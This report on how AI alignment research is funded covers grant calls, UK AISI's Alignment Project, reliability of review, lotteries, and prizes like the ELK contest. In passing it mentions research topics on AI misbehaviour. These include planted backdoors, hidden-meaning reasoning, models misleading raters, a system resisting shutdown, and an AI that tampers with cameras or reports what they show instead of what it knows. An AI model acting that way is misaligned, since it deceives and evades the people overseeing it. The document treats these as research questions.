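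Applicants first sent Open Philanthropy a 300-word expression of interest. It aimed to reply within two weeks and invited the strongest applicants to submit full proposals. Unlike OpenAI, it judged applications as they came in, so early applicants didn't have to wait for the 15 April 2025 deadline. It also encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant, because it wanted to learn how much demand there was.

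A short first stage saves applicants a lot of work when most will be rejected. Suppose 2,700 people apply for 50 grants, as in OpenAI's call. If an expression of interest takes one hour and the funder invites 250 people to spend ten hours on a full proposal, applicants spend 5,200 hours in total, or 104 per grant. With a single ten-hour form, they would spend 540 hours per grant. The funder also has only 250 proposals to read closely. However, a 300-word expression of interest may be too short to explain an unfamiliar idea, so reviewers may reject it before they understand it.

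In the first version of the call, Open Philanthropy aimed to make a decision within roughly two months of the application. In a later version of the same page, *Request for Proposals*, the two months started from the full proposal instead. An applicant who waited two weeks for the first reply and took three weeks to write the proposal could then expect an answer about 14 weeks after applying. Legal checks followed before any payment. Actual waits may have been longer than these targets.

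Even a planned call strained Open Philanthropy's staff, who had to read new applications while investigating the best of the old ones. After the deadline, Open Philanthropy kept the form open for three months for people it had asked to revise their first applications. It also accepted late applications but held them to a higher standard. It warned that replies would be slower than normal because most of the staff had moved on to later stages of the project.

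Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in five groups. It marked eight as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three others.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar | An example of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Can standard safety training remove harmful behaviour that researchers have planted in a model? |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | When do models write reasoning with hidden meanings? |
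| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Can a model's internal activity give warning of harmful actions? |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | How can researchers estimate the chance of a failure too rare to find by testing? |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Could an entirely new method align superintelligent systems? |

The areas Open Philanthropy favoured are mostly experiments on existing models. The three areas with a high bar are new kinds of AI model that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence. Yet Open Philanthropy also wrote that many current techniques would probably fail on much more capable systems, and that the remaining problems seemed to need fundamental research. It had reason to be careful with such proposals, since they are hard to judge and may take years to produce results. But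 the call asked applicants who could choose their topic to avoid these three areas, so anyone who wanted the best chance of a grant would have proposed an experiment on current models.

Open Philanthropy said that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew, which weren't necessarily the most important ones. A shortage of grantmakers therefore affected the direction of research as well as its speed. A small team with nobody who understands learning theory can't easily tell good proposals in that field from bad ones, and will sensibly steer people elsewhere. The call allowed proposals outside the list but gave them lower priority.

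A good list also takes a lot of staff time to write. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for trainee grantmakers from the research training programme MATS, explains that each section of a call usually requires a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts. With 21 sections, that is a lot of work before the first application arrives. Outside experts can correct some of the team's blind spots, but the list starts to go out of date as soon as the team publishes it. An applicant who has a new idea a month after the deadline may wait a long time for the next list. On its separate call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving says only that more calls are likely and that it hasn't decided when.

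Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants came to $46 million in 2024. Berger writes that the 2025 call helped raise the total to $157 million that year, spread over more than 200 grants. The average grant was below $785,000, still about twenty times the Long-Term Future Fund's average in its busiest period. The $157 million covers all the team's technical safety grants that year, so if the call gave away only the planned $40 million, the other $71 million of the increase came from grants outside the call.

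The call's effect is also hard to separate from other changes. Favaloro had hired more grantmakers, and Open Philanthropy had simplified its approval process for the call. Berger also says better AI models had made safety experiments more productive, so money and skilled people had become scarcer than useful ideas. Each of these changes could have increased giving without a published list. Berger's account suggests the new staff and faster approvals mattered a good deal, because Open Philanthropy had money in 2024 that it didn't manage to spend. Even after further changes in 2026 to speed up decisions, Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its work.

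### How far a list of topics changes what people work on

If applicants already work on the topics a funder chooses, the funder can support good projects without persuading anyone to change direction. The best evidence on what it costs to move researchers to a new topic comes from Kyle Myers. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) studies NIH's requests for applications, which set money aside for particular topics. Myers compared the text of each request with scientists' earlier work and found that they were much more likely to apply when the topic was close to what they already did. He used the sizes of the grants on offer to estimate how much extra money it would take to attract scientists from further away.

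In an early version of the paper, Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, which he described as a small change, would take a fourfold increase in her research money, or about $1 million more a year. At that price, Open Philanthropy's $40 million would shift 40 researchers slightly for one year. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants tended to be more productive, a benefit that might more than cover the cost.

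Moving into alignment is probably much easier than changing topic in biology. A biologist may need new equipment, new animals and staff with different skills, whereas a machine-learning researcher can often start with the same computers and programming tools. OpenAI made the move easier still by releasing code for its experiments and choosing a problem that resembled ordinary machine learning. It also gave half its grants to graduate students, who have less past work to abandon. Open Philanthropy's offer to new professors could help in the same way, by reaching them before they have built a laboratory around another topic.

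OpenAI's results are the clearest sign that a list of topics can change what alignment researchers work on. Weak-to-strong generalization was a new research direction in December 2023, so few of the recipients of those 26 grants can have worked on it for long. But the reviewers belonged to the team that had invented the topic, and may have favored proposals on it. Some applicants may also have relabeled existing projects, and the paper might have attracted many of the same people without any grants. The number of applications on each topic would help settle this, especially if OpenAI could show what rejected applicants worked on afterwards.

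Persuading people to work on the funder's questions is useful only if the questions are good. Howell, Rathje and colleagues tested this in *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2021), a study of research contracts that the US Air Force gave to small firms. The Air Force ran two kinds of competition at the same time. In one it specified the technology it wanted, and in the other firms could propose anything they thought it could use. The economists compared firms that scored just above the cut-off for an award with firms just below it.

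Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital by about five percentage points and made it more likely to sell its technology to the military. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on either, but did make firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme. The open competitions attracted younger firms with less experience of military contracts. The economists found that this didn't explain the whole difference, so the freedom to choose a topic also seems to have mattered.

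The result is a limited warning for alignment funders. Firms often know more than the Air Force about what new technology can do and what customers will pay for, so it makes sense to let them choose their projects. But a machine-learning researcher new to alignment may know less than the funder about which problems matter. Alignment research also has no equivalent of venture capital to show early on which ideas were good. Open Philanthropy's areas were much broader than a typical military specification, so a researcher studying how models mislead the people rating them could still choose the model, task and method.

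The danger of repeat awards applies more directly here. A group that has learned to write proposals for one funder's favourite topics can keep winning grants after those topics have stopped being useful. This is more likely when one funder supplies most of the money and its evaluators prefer what they already understand. A funder could reduce this risk by reserving part of each call's budget for proposals on unlisted topics and having different people judge them. Open Philanthropy allowed such proposals but doesn't seem to have reserved money for them.

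Some newer calls treat their listed topics as suggestions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the AI company's service for adapting models through further training. Its list of topics is deliberately incomplete, and it invites any safety project that more credits would speed up. For some topics it also outlines a first experiment, such as training a model in defensive computer security and measuring how much this also helps attackers, which gives newcomers somewhere to start. The company says that negative results would also be useful in research on whether safeguards can survive later changes to a model, which makes a risky project on that topic somewhat safer to propose.

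However, credits restrict researchers in another way. They pay for experiments on open-weight models using one company's service, so they steer people towards questions that such experiments can answer and are of little use to theorists.

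## The UK Alignment Project and the reliability of expert review

Theorists had a better chance with the Alignment Project, the fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025. Its first round drew more than 800 applications, and the 60 winning projects range from economic theory to the mathematics of model training. In such a competitive round, the quality of the funded work depends heavily on whether reviewers can tell which proposals are best. Research on grant review suggests that reviewers can roughly separate stronger proposals from weaker ones, but not precisely enough to pick the best 60 out of 800.

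### How UK AISI chose

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government. Applicants had six weeks to ask for between £50,000 and £1 million. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that helped pay for the fund, also advertised up to £5 million in Amazon computing credits. By February 2026, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

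The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage application process. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and when, and 200 on the budget. Those on the shortlist then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a research sponsor, an expert assigned by UK AISI to advise on methods, risks and costs. An independent panel assessed the full proposals, and each organisation backing the fund could also score them by its own criteria.

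Sponsors also judged the expressions of interest, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The institute kept sponsors off the final panel so that they couldn't argue for proposals they had helped to write.

| Stage | Proposals | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | over 800 | 101 | about 1 in 8 |
| Full proposal | 101 | 60 | about 3 in 5 |

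The independent panel never assessed the roughly 700 proposals that failed at the first stage. UK AISI planned to finish that stage within a week of the deadline. Reading 800 applications once, at 15 minutes each, would take 200 hours, or a full week's work for five people.

Reviewers asked whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. A proposal had to meet all five criteria, so an applicant couldn't make up for doubts about feasibility with an unusually original idea. This may have excluded risky research, depending on how high reviewers set the threshold for each criterion. Rejected applicants got no individual feedback, but they could revise their proposals for a later round.

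UK AISI planned to give applicants its final decisions by 19 November, ten weeks after the deadline. It announced the awards on 20 February 2026, 13 weeks after the planned date. Ministers timed the announcement for the end of an AI summit in India, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so winners may have heard privately before then. OpenAI's late contribution paid for extra projects, so some applicants probably benefited from it.

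Some applicants had worried in August that the schedule was too fast. UK AISI wanted projects to start about two weeks after signing, and one applicant pointed out that this left no time to recruit anyone. UK AISI replied that applicants could include hiring time in their plans or ask to start as late as March 2026. It recommended that projects it paid for directly last four to six months, and that others last six months to two years. Eight weeks of hiring would use about a third of a six-month project.

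UK AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their progress. A university can easily cover the first month's salaries, but a nonprofit with a payroll of £50,000 a month needs at least that much in the bank before it can start, unless UK AISI agrees to an advance. Independent researchers could apply, but an organisation usually had to receive and manage the grant for them.

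### The projects

One of the 60 grants went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who work on mechanism design and information design, the study of how to set rules and control who knows what so that people pursuing their own interests still produce a good result. They plan to apply these fields to AI systems. A developer can choose what an AI system remembers, whereas an employer can't make an employee forget something. UK AISI describes the project as a study of whether such choices offer ways to shape a system's behaviour that don't exist with people.

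The physicist Eva Silverstein and her Stanford colleague Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Many settings of a model can do well on the training data, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein helped develop a method, Energy Conserving Descent, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The team will first test whether it works on models of meaningful size. If it does, they will try to use it to steer training away from solutions that are simple but misaligned.

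Two other Stanford projects are also mathematical. Benjamin Van Roy is building a general model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a study of what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

The UK fund was more open to theory than Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, and several of the fund's advisers are theorists. Two of them, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, told the AI Security Institute that they favour methods with provable guarantees. OpenAI said such research is worth funding because it would still matter if today's leading methods fail on more capable systems. A field with several funders can cover more approaches if their tastes differ.

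The grants paid for alignment research by people from other disciplines, but it is unclear how much of that research would have happened without them, because many economists and physicists were turning to AI anyway. UK AISI could find out more by checking how many of the 41 shortlisted teams it rejected went ahead without its money.

Applications came from 42 countries, and the winning ones came from eight. Without knowing how many applications came from each country, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers favoured familiar institutions.

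### No second round in 2026

By August 2026 UK AISI no longer expected to hold the second round it had planned for that summer, although it said in a notice on the fund's website that other academic grant programmes would probably follow. Some of the staff who had run the fund also left to start a new research organisation, Resolution. UK AISI gave no reason for the decision in its notice, so their departure may have been unrelated.

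The change could waste months of a rejected applicant's work. If she failed at the first stage in September 2025 and spent the spring improving her proposal for the summer round, she would have learned in August, almost a year after her rejection, that she had nowhere to send it. A funder that can't promise another round could at least offer to pass good proposals to other funders.

UK AISI's earlier Systemic AI Safety grants were slower still, even though it first advertised them as fast. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) on 22 May. It expected to make around 20 exploratory grants and said that applications would open in due course. Its guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), dates from October and no longer has "fast" in the title.

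The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced the 20 winners, each with up to £200,000. It is undated, but it uses the name the institute adopted in February 2025. The projects were under way by June 2025, according to the institute's *Grants* page. The awards therefore came roughly 9 to 13 months after the first announcement.

| | Systemic AI Safety grants | Alignment Project |
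|---|---|---|
| First announcement | 22 May 2024 | 30 July 2025 |
| Applications open | About October 2024 | 30 July 2025 |
| Awards announced | February to June 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Announcement to awards | About 9 to 13 months | Just under 7 months |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Grants | 20 | 60 |

Much of the difference comes from when applications opened. The Alignment Project took applications from the day it launched, while researchers had to wait about five months to apply for the systemic grants. The systemic grants also involved more than 150 outside reviewers and two other public funding bodies, which probably took time to coordinate. Most of the 20 projects, such as one on risk training for union workers, concerned the effects of AI on society, so they added little alignment research.

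UK AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, had a quicker schedule. UK AISI promised a shortlisting decision in two to four weeks, about two weeks for applicants to complete the full form, and a final decision within another four weeks. The whole process would take eight to ten weeks if UK AISI met its targets.

### How often reviewers agree

Two groups of experts who read the same proposals often choose different winners. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) summarises much of the evidence. In one study it cites, Graves and colleagues (2011) took the scores that Australian panels had given to 2,705 applications and simulated what would have happened with other reviewers. Of the 620 applications that won funding, 59% would sometimes have lost, and only 9% of all applications won every time in the simulation.

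If the Alignment Project's reviewers were about as consistent as the Australian panels, around 35 of its 60 grantees could have lost with a different set of reviewers. That would mean many rejected proposals were probably about as good as many of the successful ones. It wouldn't mean that reviewers chose more than half the winners by luck, because some of the 35 would have lost only rarely.

Discussing proposals in a meeting doesn't reliably make scores more consistent between panels. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) had two panels score the same 65 proposals. The panels' final scores agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores from before the meeting. Pier and colleagues (2017) found that discussion made the members of a panel agree more with each other but less with other panels. One explanation is that each panel settles on the view of whoever argues best. Carpenter and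 colleagues (2015) found that discussion still moved about one application in ten across the funding line, more often down than up.

Averaging more independent scores is a simpler remedy, up to a point. Sorrell and colleagues (2018) studied 1,561 outside reviews of 280 applications and found that the average score predicted a funding board's decision much better than any one reviewer's score. Using more than four reviewers brought no material improvement. Doubling the number of reviewers would raise the total cost of a competition by only about a tenth, based on an estimate cited in *Reforming research funding* (Bornmann and Schweiger, 2025). In that estimate, applicants bear about 85% of the cost, while reaching decisions accounts for 10% and administration for the other 5%.

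The harder problem is finding enough qualified people, which held Open Philanthropy back for a year or two. Some funders have tried AI instead. In a British cybersecurity competition run by CRANE, AI rejected half of the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had agreed, after a backlash, to look at every application again, which probably cancelled out any time the AI had saved.

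### Whether high scores lead to good research

The largest study that Wang cites suggests that reviewers are barely able, even on average, to identify the projects that turn out well. Lauer and colleagues (2015) looked at 6,873 grants from NIH's heart and lung institute. In a random pair of these grants where one led to a paper among the most-cited 10% and the other did not, reviewers had given the more successful grant the better score about 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Other studies are more favourable. Gallo and colleagues (2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and later citations at a funder of biological research.

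These studies probably understate what reviewers can do, because they cover only projects that won funding. If a funder supports the top tenth of its applicants, all the winners have high scores, and small differences between high scores may predict little. The same reviewers might still be good at telling the top tenth from the bottom half. To check this, researchers need to know how rejected projects would have done.

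When a US stimulus law temporarily raised NIH's spending, its heart and lung institute funded 165 grants that it would normally have rejected, along with 458 that met its usual standard. Danthi and colleagues (2015) found no clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per dollar. The extra grants were shorter and smaller. They had also only just missed the standard, so the result doesn't show how the weakest applications would have performed.

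Guthrie and colleagues (2018) reviewed 105 studies and concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance. The clearest effect they found was a bias against innovative work. The same bias may affect renewals, since Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) report that NIH reviewers seem to penalise scientists who change direction, whereas HHMI encourages its investigators to do so.

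Bias against new ideas would do more harm in alignment research than in an established science, because no one has shown which approach will work on systems much more capable than people. Alignment reviewers also can't yet correct their judgement by checking earlier decisions against how well the research works on superintelligent AI, whereas biologists can look back at 30 years of grants and citations.

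The evidence supports using reviewers to remove weak proposals and pick out a few exceptional ones. It gives much less support for using their scores to set an exact cutoff between the 60th and 61st proposals.

### Partial lotteries

A partial lottery chooses at random between proposals when reviewers can't decide between them. The Health Research Council of New Zealand introduced one in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. The British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation now use partial lotteries too, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025).

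Most of these funders set a minimum standard and draw at random from everything above it. The Swiss method takes more account of how sure the reviewers are. The foundation estimates a score for each proposal and a range within which its true quality plausibly lies. If it can afford three grants, the third-highest score becomes a provisional funding line. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range lies above the line, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and draws at random from the rest to fill the remaining places.

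Here is how the two methods would treat six made-up proposals competing for three grants, when the minimum standard excludes only proposal F.

| Proposal | Score | Plausible range | Ordinary ranking | Swiss lottery | Lottery above a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.5 to 9.5 | Funded | Funded | 60% chance |
| B | 7.5 | 6.5 to 8.4 | Funded | 50% chance | 60% chance |
| C | 7.2 | 6.4 to 8.0 | Funded | 50% chance | 60% chance |
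| D | 7.0 | 6.2 to 7.8 | Rejected | 50% chance | 60% chance |
| E | 6.8 | 5.9 to 7.6 | Rejected | 50% chance | 60% chance |
| F | 4.5 | 3.8 to 5.2 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The funding line is C's score, 7.2. An ordinary ranking funds C and rejects D over a gap of 0.2 points, although the reviewers can't really tell them apart. The Swiss lottery funds A and draws two winners from B, C, D and E. The simpler lottery is flawed because it gives A a 40% chance of losing to clearly worse proposals.

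Lotteries give up some expected quality. In the example, the three proposals funded by the ordinary ranking score 23.7 in total. The Swiss lottery would average 23.25, about 2% less, and the simpler lottery 22.5, about 5% less. Goldberg and colleagues prove more generally that a funder who knows exactly how scores relate to quality can always do at least as well by choosing the proposals with the best prospects as by drawing lots.

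They argue that funders don't have this knowledge and should therefore guard against being badly wrong. Suppose two proposals have overlapping ranges and there is money for only one. If the reviewers share a bias, a funder that always picks the higher score may pick the worse proposal every time, while a coin toss would pick the better one half the time. Their method, MERIT, extends this reasoning to thousands of proposals. It sets each proposal's chance of winning to maximize how many of the best proposals the funder can expect to fund in the worst case the ranges allow. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better.

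For the six proposals above, MERIT would give the same chances as the Swiss lottery, but the two methods can differ when the ranges overlap in more complicated ways. Goldberg and colleagues tested both on simulated data modelled on Swiss grants and two large AI conferences. They did about equally well on average quality, but MERIT did better in the worst case.

Supporters also expect that lotteries could reduce the time reviewers spend on close calls, give applicants less reason to keep polishing their proposals, and help unknown researchers compete with famous ones. So far the evidence is mostly about whether researchers accept lotteries. Applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured random selection by roughly two to one in a survey by Liu and colleagues (2020). Philipps (2022) found that scientists generally reject a pure lottery but accept one held after reviewers have screened the proposals.

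The best reason for alignment funders to use a partial lottery may be that it would give them a fair comparison between funded and unfunded teams, which they lack. Suppose UK AISI's panel had sorted its 101 full proposals into 40 clear winners, 21 clear losers and 40 it couldn't separate, then funded the winners and 20 of the last group at random. It would still have made 60 grants. Two years later, it could estimate the effect of funding by comparing the 20 teams drawn with the 20 that weren't. Groups that small would reveal only a large effect, but combining several rounds could reveal a smaller one.

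A lottery wouldn't necessarily make grants arrive sooner, since reviewers would still have to read every application first. Bornmann and Schweiger suggest that journals review a study's plan before the research begins and that funders then draw lots among the plans that pass. This could even delay grants, because researchers would have to wait for a journal as well as a funder, though they would at least get a published plan out of a failed application. The scheme also suits projects that end in a paper better than those that produce software.

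### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given one to each reviewer in one of its programmes since 2017. NSF has proposed trials in its 2027 budget request. Fast Grants and the Long-Term Future Fund used a milder version when they backed projects that one or two people strongly favoured.

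The argument for golden tickets is that averaging scores hides one reviewer's valuable enthusiasm. If three reviewers give one proposal 8, 3 and 3, and another 5, 5 and 4, both average about 4.7. The first might be a brilliant idea that only one reviewer understood, or an ordinary idea that one reviewer overrated.

Wang tested the argument on 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by ICLR, a large AI conference. ICLR publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects, and many of these papers later appeared elsewhere and attracted citations. Wang asked which rejected papers the conference should have added if it had had room for 10% more, and compared several ways of choosing them against a random draw.

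| How to choose the extra papers | Average citation rank, compared with a random draw |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 percentile points higher |
| Highest single score | 5.6 points higher |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | 1.9 points higher, not clearly different from zero |
| One reviewer far more enthusiastic than the rest | 1.1 points lower, not clearly different from zero |

Choosing the papers that had come closest to acceptance worked best, and choosing those that a lone reviewer had championed did no better than chance. Wang also matched 698 pairs of rejected papers. Both papers in a pair had the same average score, but only one had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. The two groups' later citations were almost identical.

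This is evidence against the simplest case for golden tickets, but Wang didn't observe anyone using one. A reviewer with a single ticket would probably save it for a proposal she had special reason to believe in, and her score might not reflect that reason. Wang measured average citations, whereas a golden ticket is meant to fund the rare project that changes a field. Wang also couldn't find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers. Finally, Wang studied finished papers, which are easier for reviewers to judge than plans for research that may not work.

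The same results are mildly encouraging about expert review. Even among rejected papers, reviewers' average scores predicted later citations better than chance, so a funder with a little extra money has some reason to fund the next proposals in its ranking. The results don't rule out a lottery among proposals near the cutoff, because Wang's random draw included the worst rejected papers as well as those that were nearly accepted.

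There is little evidence from real grants. ARPA-E, a US energy research agency, lets its programme directors choose projects without having to follow a review panel's recommendations. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that the directors tended to pick proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and that this didn't significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance. Bloch and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed Villum's grantees about risk, but didn't compare the grantees' results with those of other applicants.

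Alignment funders could help fill this gap cheaply. They would need to keep every reviewer's score, mark the grants made because one reviewer was enthusiastic, and check a few years later how those projects did compared with others that had similar average scores. The Long-Term Future Fund made hundreds of grants under a rule of this kind. If its managers recorded their votes, someone could still make this comparison.

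## Prizes for alignment research

Prizes pay only for finished work, so funders don't have to rely on reviewers' predictions about which projects will succeed. But most entrants win nothing, and judges have to recognise a good result, which is easy for some alignment problems and very hard for others.

### Who can afford to enter

Suppose a contest gives each entrant a one-in-six chance of winning $8,000, roughly the odds and average prize in a large alignment contest of 2022. An entry takes a week and costs $1,000 in lost pay. Entrants win $1,333 on average, for a net gain of $333.

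A salaried researcher with $50,000 in savings and an independent researcher with $1,500 are both thinking of entering. Assume both care about proportional changes in their savings, so halving them would be as bad as doubling them would be good.

| | Salaried researcher | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Savings if she wins | $57,000 | $8,500 |
| Savings if she loses | $49,000 | $500 |
| Entering is as good or bad for her as | Gaining about $250 | Losing about $700 |
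| Chance of winning she needs before entering is worthwhile | 13% | 39% |

The bet is profitable on average, but the independent researcher should stay out unless she is unusually confident. The difference is often larger in practice, because a salaried researcher may be able to write her entry in working hours and lose no pay. Contests therefore suit people who already have an income and some free time. Alexander Turner, whom the Long-Term Future Fund later supported, won an alignment prize in 2018 for an idea he developed in his spare time, alongside coursework and research on designing molecules.

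Contests can also waste effort, as crowded calls for proposals do. The waste comes when many entrants work out the same idea separately. But unlike a proposal, a contest entry is itself research, and other people can use a losing entry if the entrant publishes it.

A funder can take on some of the entrants' risk by paying finalists. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises one such contest, Moonshots, which isn't specific to alignment. The Laude Institute gives eight teams $250,000 each to develop their projects for six months, after which they compete for $10 million. The losing teams still have their costs paid, but a committee must choose the eight teams in advance, so the funder gives up much of the advantage of a prize.

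### What the contests produced

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, held a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to say truthfully what it knows when people can't check the answer. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an essay encouraging people to enter, explains the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system runs the vault's defences, and its trainers want it to tell them whether a robber took the diamond. They can check the cameras, but the robber or the AI system may have tampered with them. If the trainers reward answers that match the camera images, the system may learn to report what the images show instead of what it knows.

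The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered up to $50,000 for a proposed way to train an AI system to report what it knows. ARC then looked for a counterexample to each proposal, a situation in which a system trained that way would still give a clearly wrong answer despite knowing better. *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that ARC could find a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of so far. No prize exceeded $20,000, and the contest left the problem unsolved.

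ARC received 197 proposals and paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal. If each took 40 hours to write, ARC got nearly 7,900 hours of work, more than four years of one person's time, for about $35 an hour. That is cheap for skilled work, partly because 141 of the proposals earned nothing.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, offered up to $100,000 for a dataset of tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) reports that eleven datasets won the lowest prize, $5,000, and none won more. In one of them, a model had to finish a famous saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. No entry was good enough for the larger prizes, so the organisers didn't have to spend that money, whereas a grantmaker can't recover money from disappointing projects.

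Other researchers could easily run these datasets on newer models. Wei and colleagues at Google did so in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, using a model trained with about five times as much computation. Performance kept getting worse with size on only four of the eleven tasks. The contest produced useful tests, but much of what they seemed to show about larger models was soon out of date.

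The AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for work on two conceptual problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its developers intended. The other was the shutdown problem of how to design a capable system that won't resist being switched off. Entrants needed no experience. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* describes the questions as very open-ended and also offers money for defining them more concretely. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 towards the shutdown contest, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards*.

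The table also lists two judged contests for written work. The AI Alignment Prize was the earliest of the five, and Turner won his money in a later round. Open Philanthropy ran the AI Worldviews Contest to find arguments that might change its views on AI risk and on how soon advanced AI would arrive.

| Contest | Awards | What entrants produced |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round (2017) | 6 winners from over 40 entries, $15,000 in total | Articles, mostly theoretical |
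| ELK contest (2022) | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions from 197 proposals, $274,000 in total | Training strategies |
| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) | 11 prizes of $5,000 | Datasets |
| AI Alignment Awards (2022–23) | 7 prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and 5 honourable mentions from 118 entries | Essays |
| AI Worldviews Contest (2023) | 6 winners, $225,000 in total | Essays on AI risk and timelines |

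The organisers don't seem to have published how many entrants were still working on alignment a few years later. Turner stayed and received several grants, but he might have done so without the prize. Contests could also help newcomers indirectly. Sempere found that Long-Term Future Fund grantees who had already done similar work were more successful, and a good contest entry gives an unknown applicant such work to show. Organisers could test this by comparing how many entrants who narrowly won and how many who narrowly missed later got a grant or a job in the field.

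### Measurable targets and open questions

ARC's newer contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, has a target that anyone can measure. Contestants write a program that reads a small neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and estimates its average output over random inputs. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) says the contest begins with networks that have random weights and eight hidden layers, each 256 units wide. The organisers can check an estimate by running the network on a huge number of random inputs and averaging the outputs. Entrants can do the same, so they can tell whether they are improving before they submit. ARC started with a warm-up round in June 2026 and planned at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds.

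In the ELK contest, a counterexample was enough to show that a proposal failed, but a proposal with no known counterexample could still be wrong. In effect, ARC paid for ideas that its own researchers found interesting or hard to refute. Entrants couldn't test their ideas against that standard on their own, and other judges might have chosen different winners.

But a measurable target may be a poor substitute for the real problem. A method for predicting a network's behaviour from its weights might one day reveal failures too rare to appear in tests. But ARC's first networks are untrained, so the method that works best on them may not work on a trained model. ARC expects to change the setup in later rounds, which could reduce this risk.

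Entrants with a measurable target may also soon be competing mainly against AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten problems that have public benchmarks, such as deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour and used the score to improve it. The best AI methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because benchmarks can measure success on them, and they contrast them with ELK, which has no such measure.

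AI agents have started collecting small prizes. In 2007, the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who found sign errors in his online notes, and in September 2026 an AI agent claimed the money, according to FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker*. A funder that only wants a better method should welcome such entrants, but one that hopes to bring people into alignment research would get much less for its money, because the winner might be whoever could pay for the most computing.

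Entries on unclear problems are harder to judge, but some contests have managed it. A judge doesn't need to know the final answer to say that one essay has improved her understanding more than another. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano report in *From Announcement* that entries in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize were so much better than expected that the organisers tripled the prize money. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists awards of $25,000 to $50,000 for essays on questions that nobody could yet settle. Open Philanthropy was well placed to judge these essays because it wanted arguments that would inform its own decisions.

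These contests show that judges can find writing they value, but recognising a solution is harder. It is also unclear how much a short essay can achieve. When the AI Alignment Awards began, a researcher who had worked on the shutdown problem for years welcomed the attention but doubted that 500-word essays, judged first by about ten students, would lead to real progress. The organisers seem to have intended the essay as a first step towards longer work. That is probably the best use of a contest on an unclear problem, provided the winners can then get money to continue. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, on how AI systems should treat one another, offers follow-on funding as well as a $20,000 first prize.

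### Grants and prizes from the Corrigibility Research Fund

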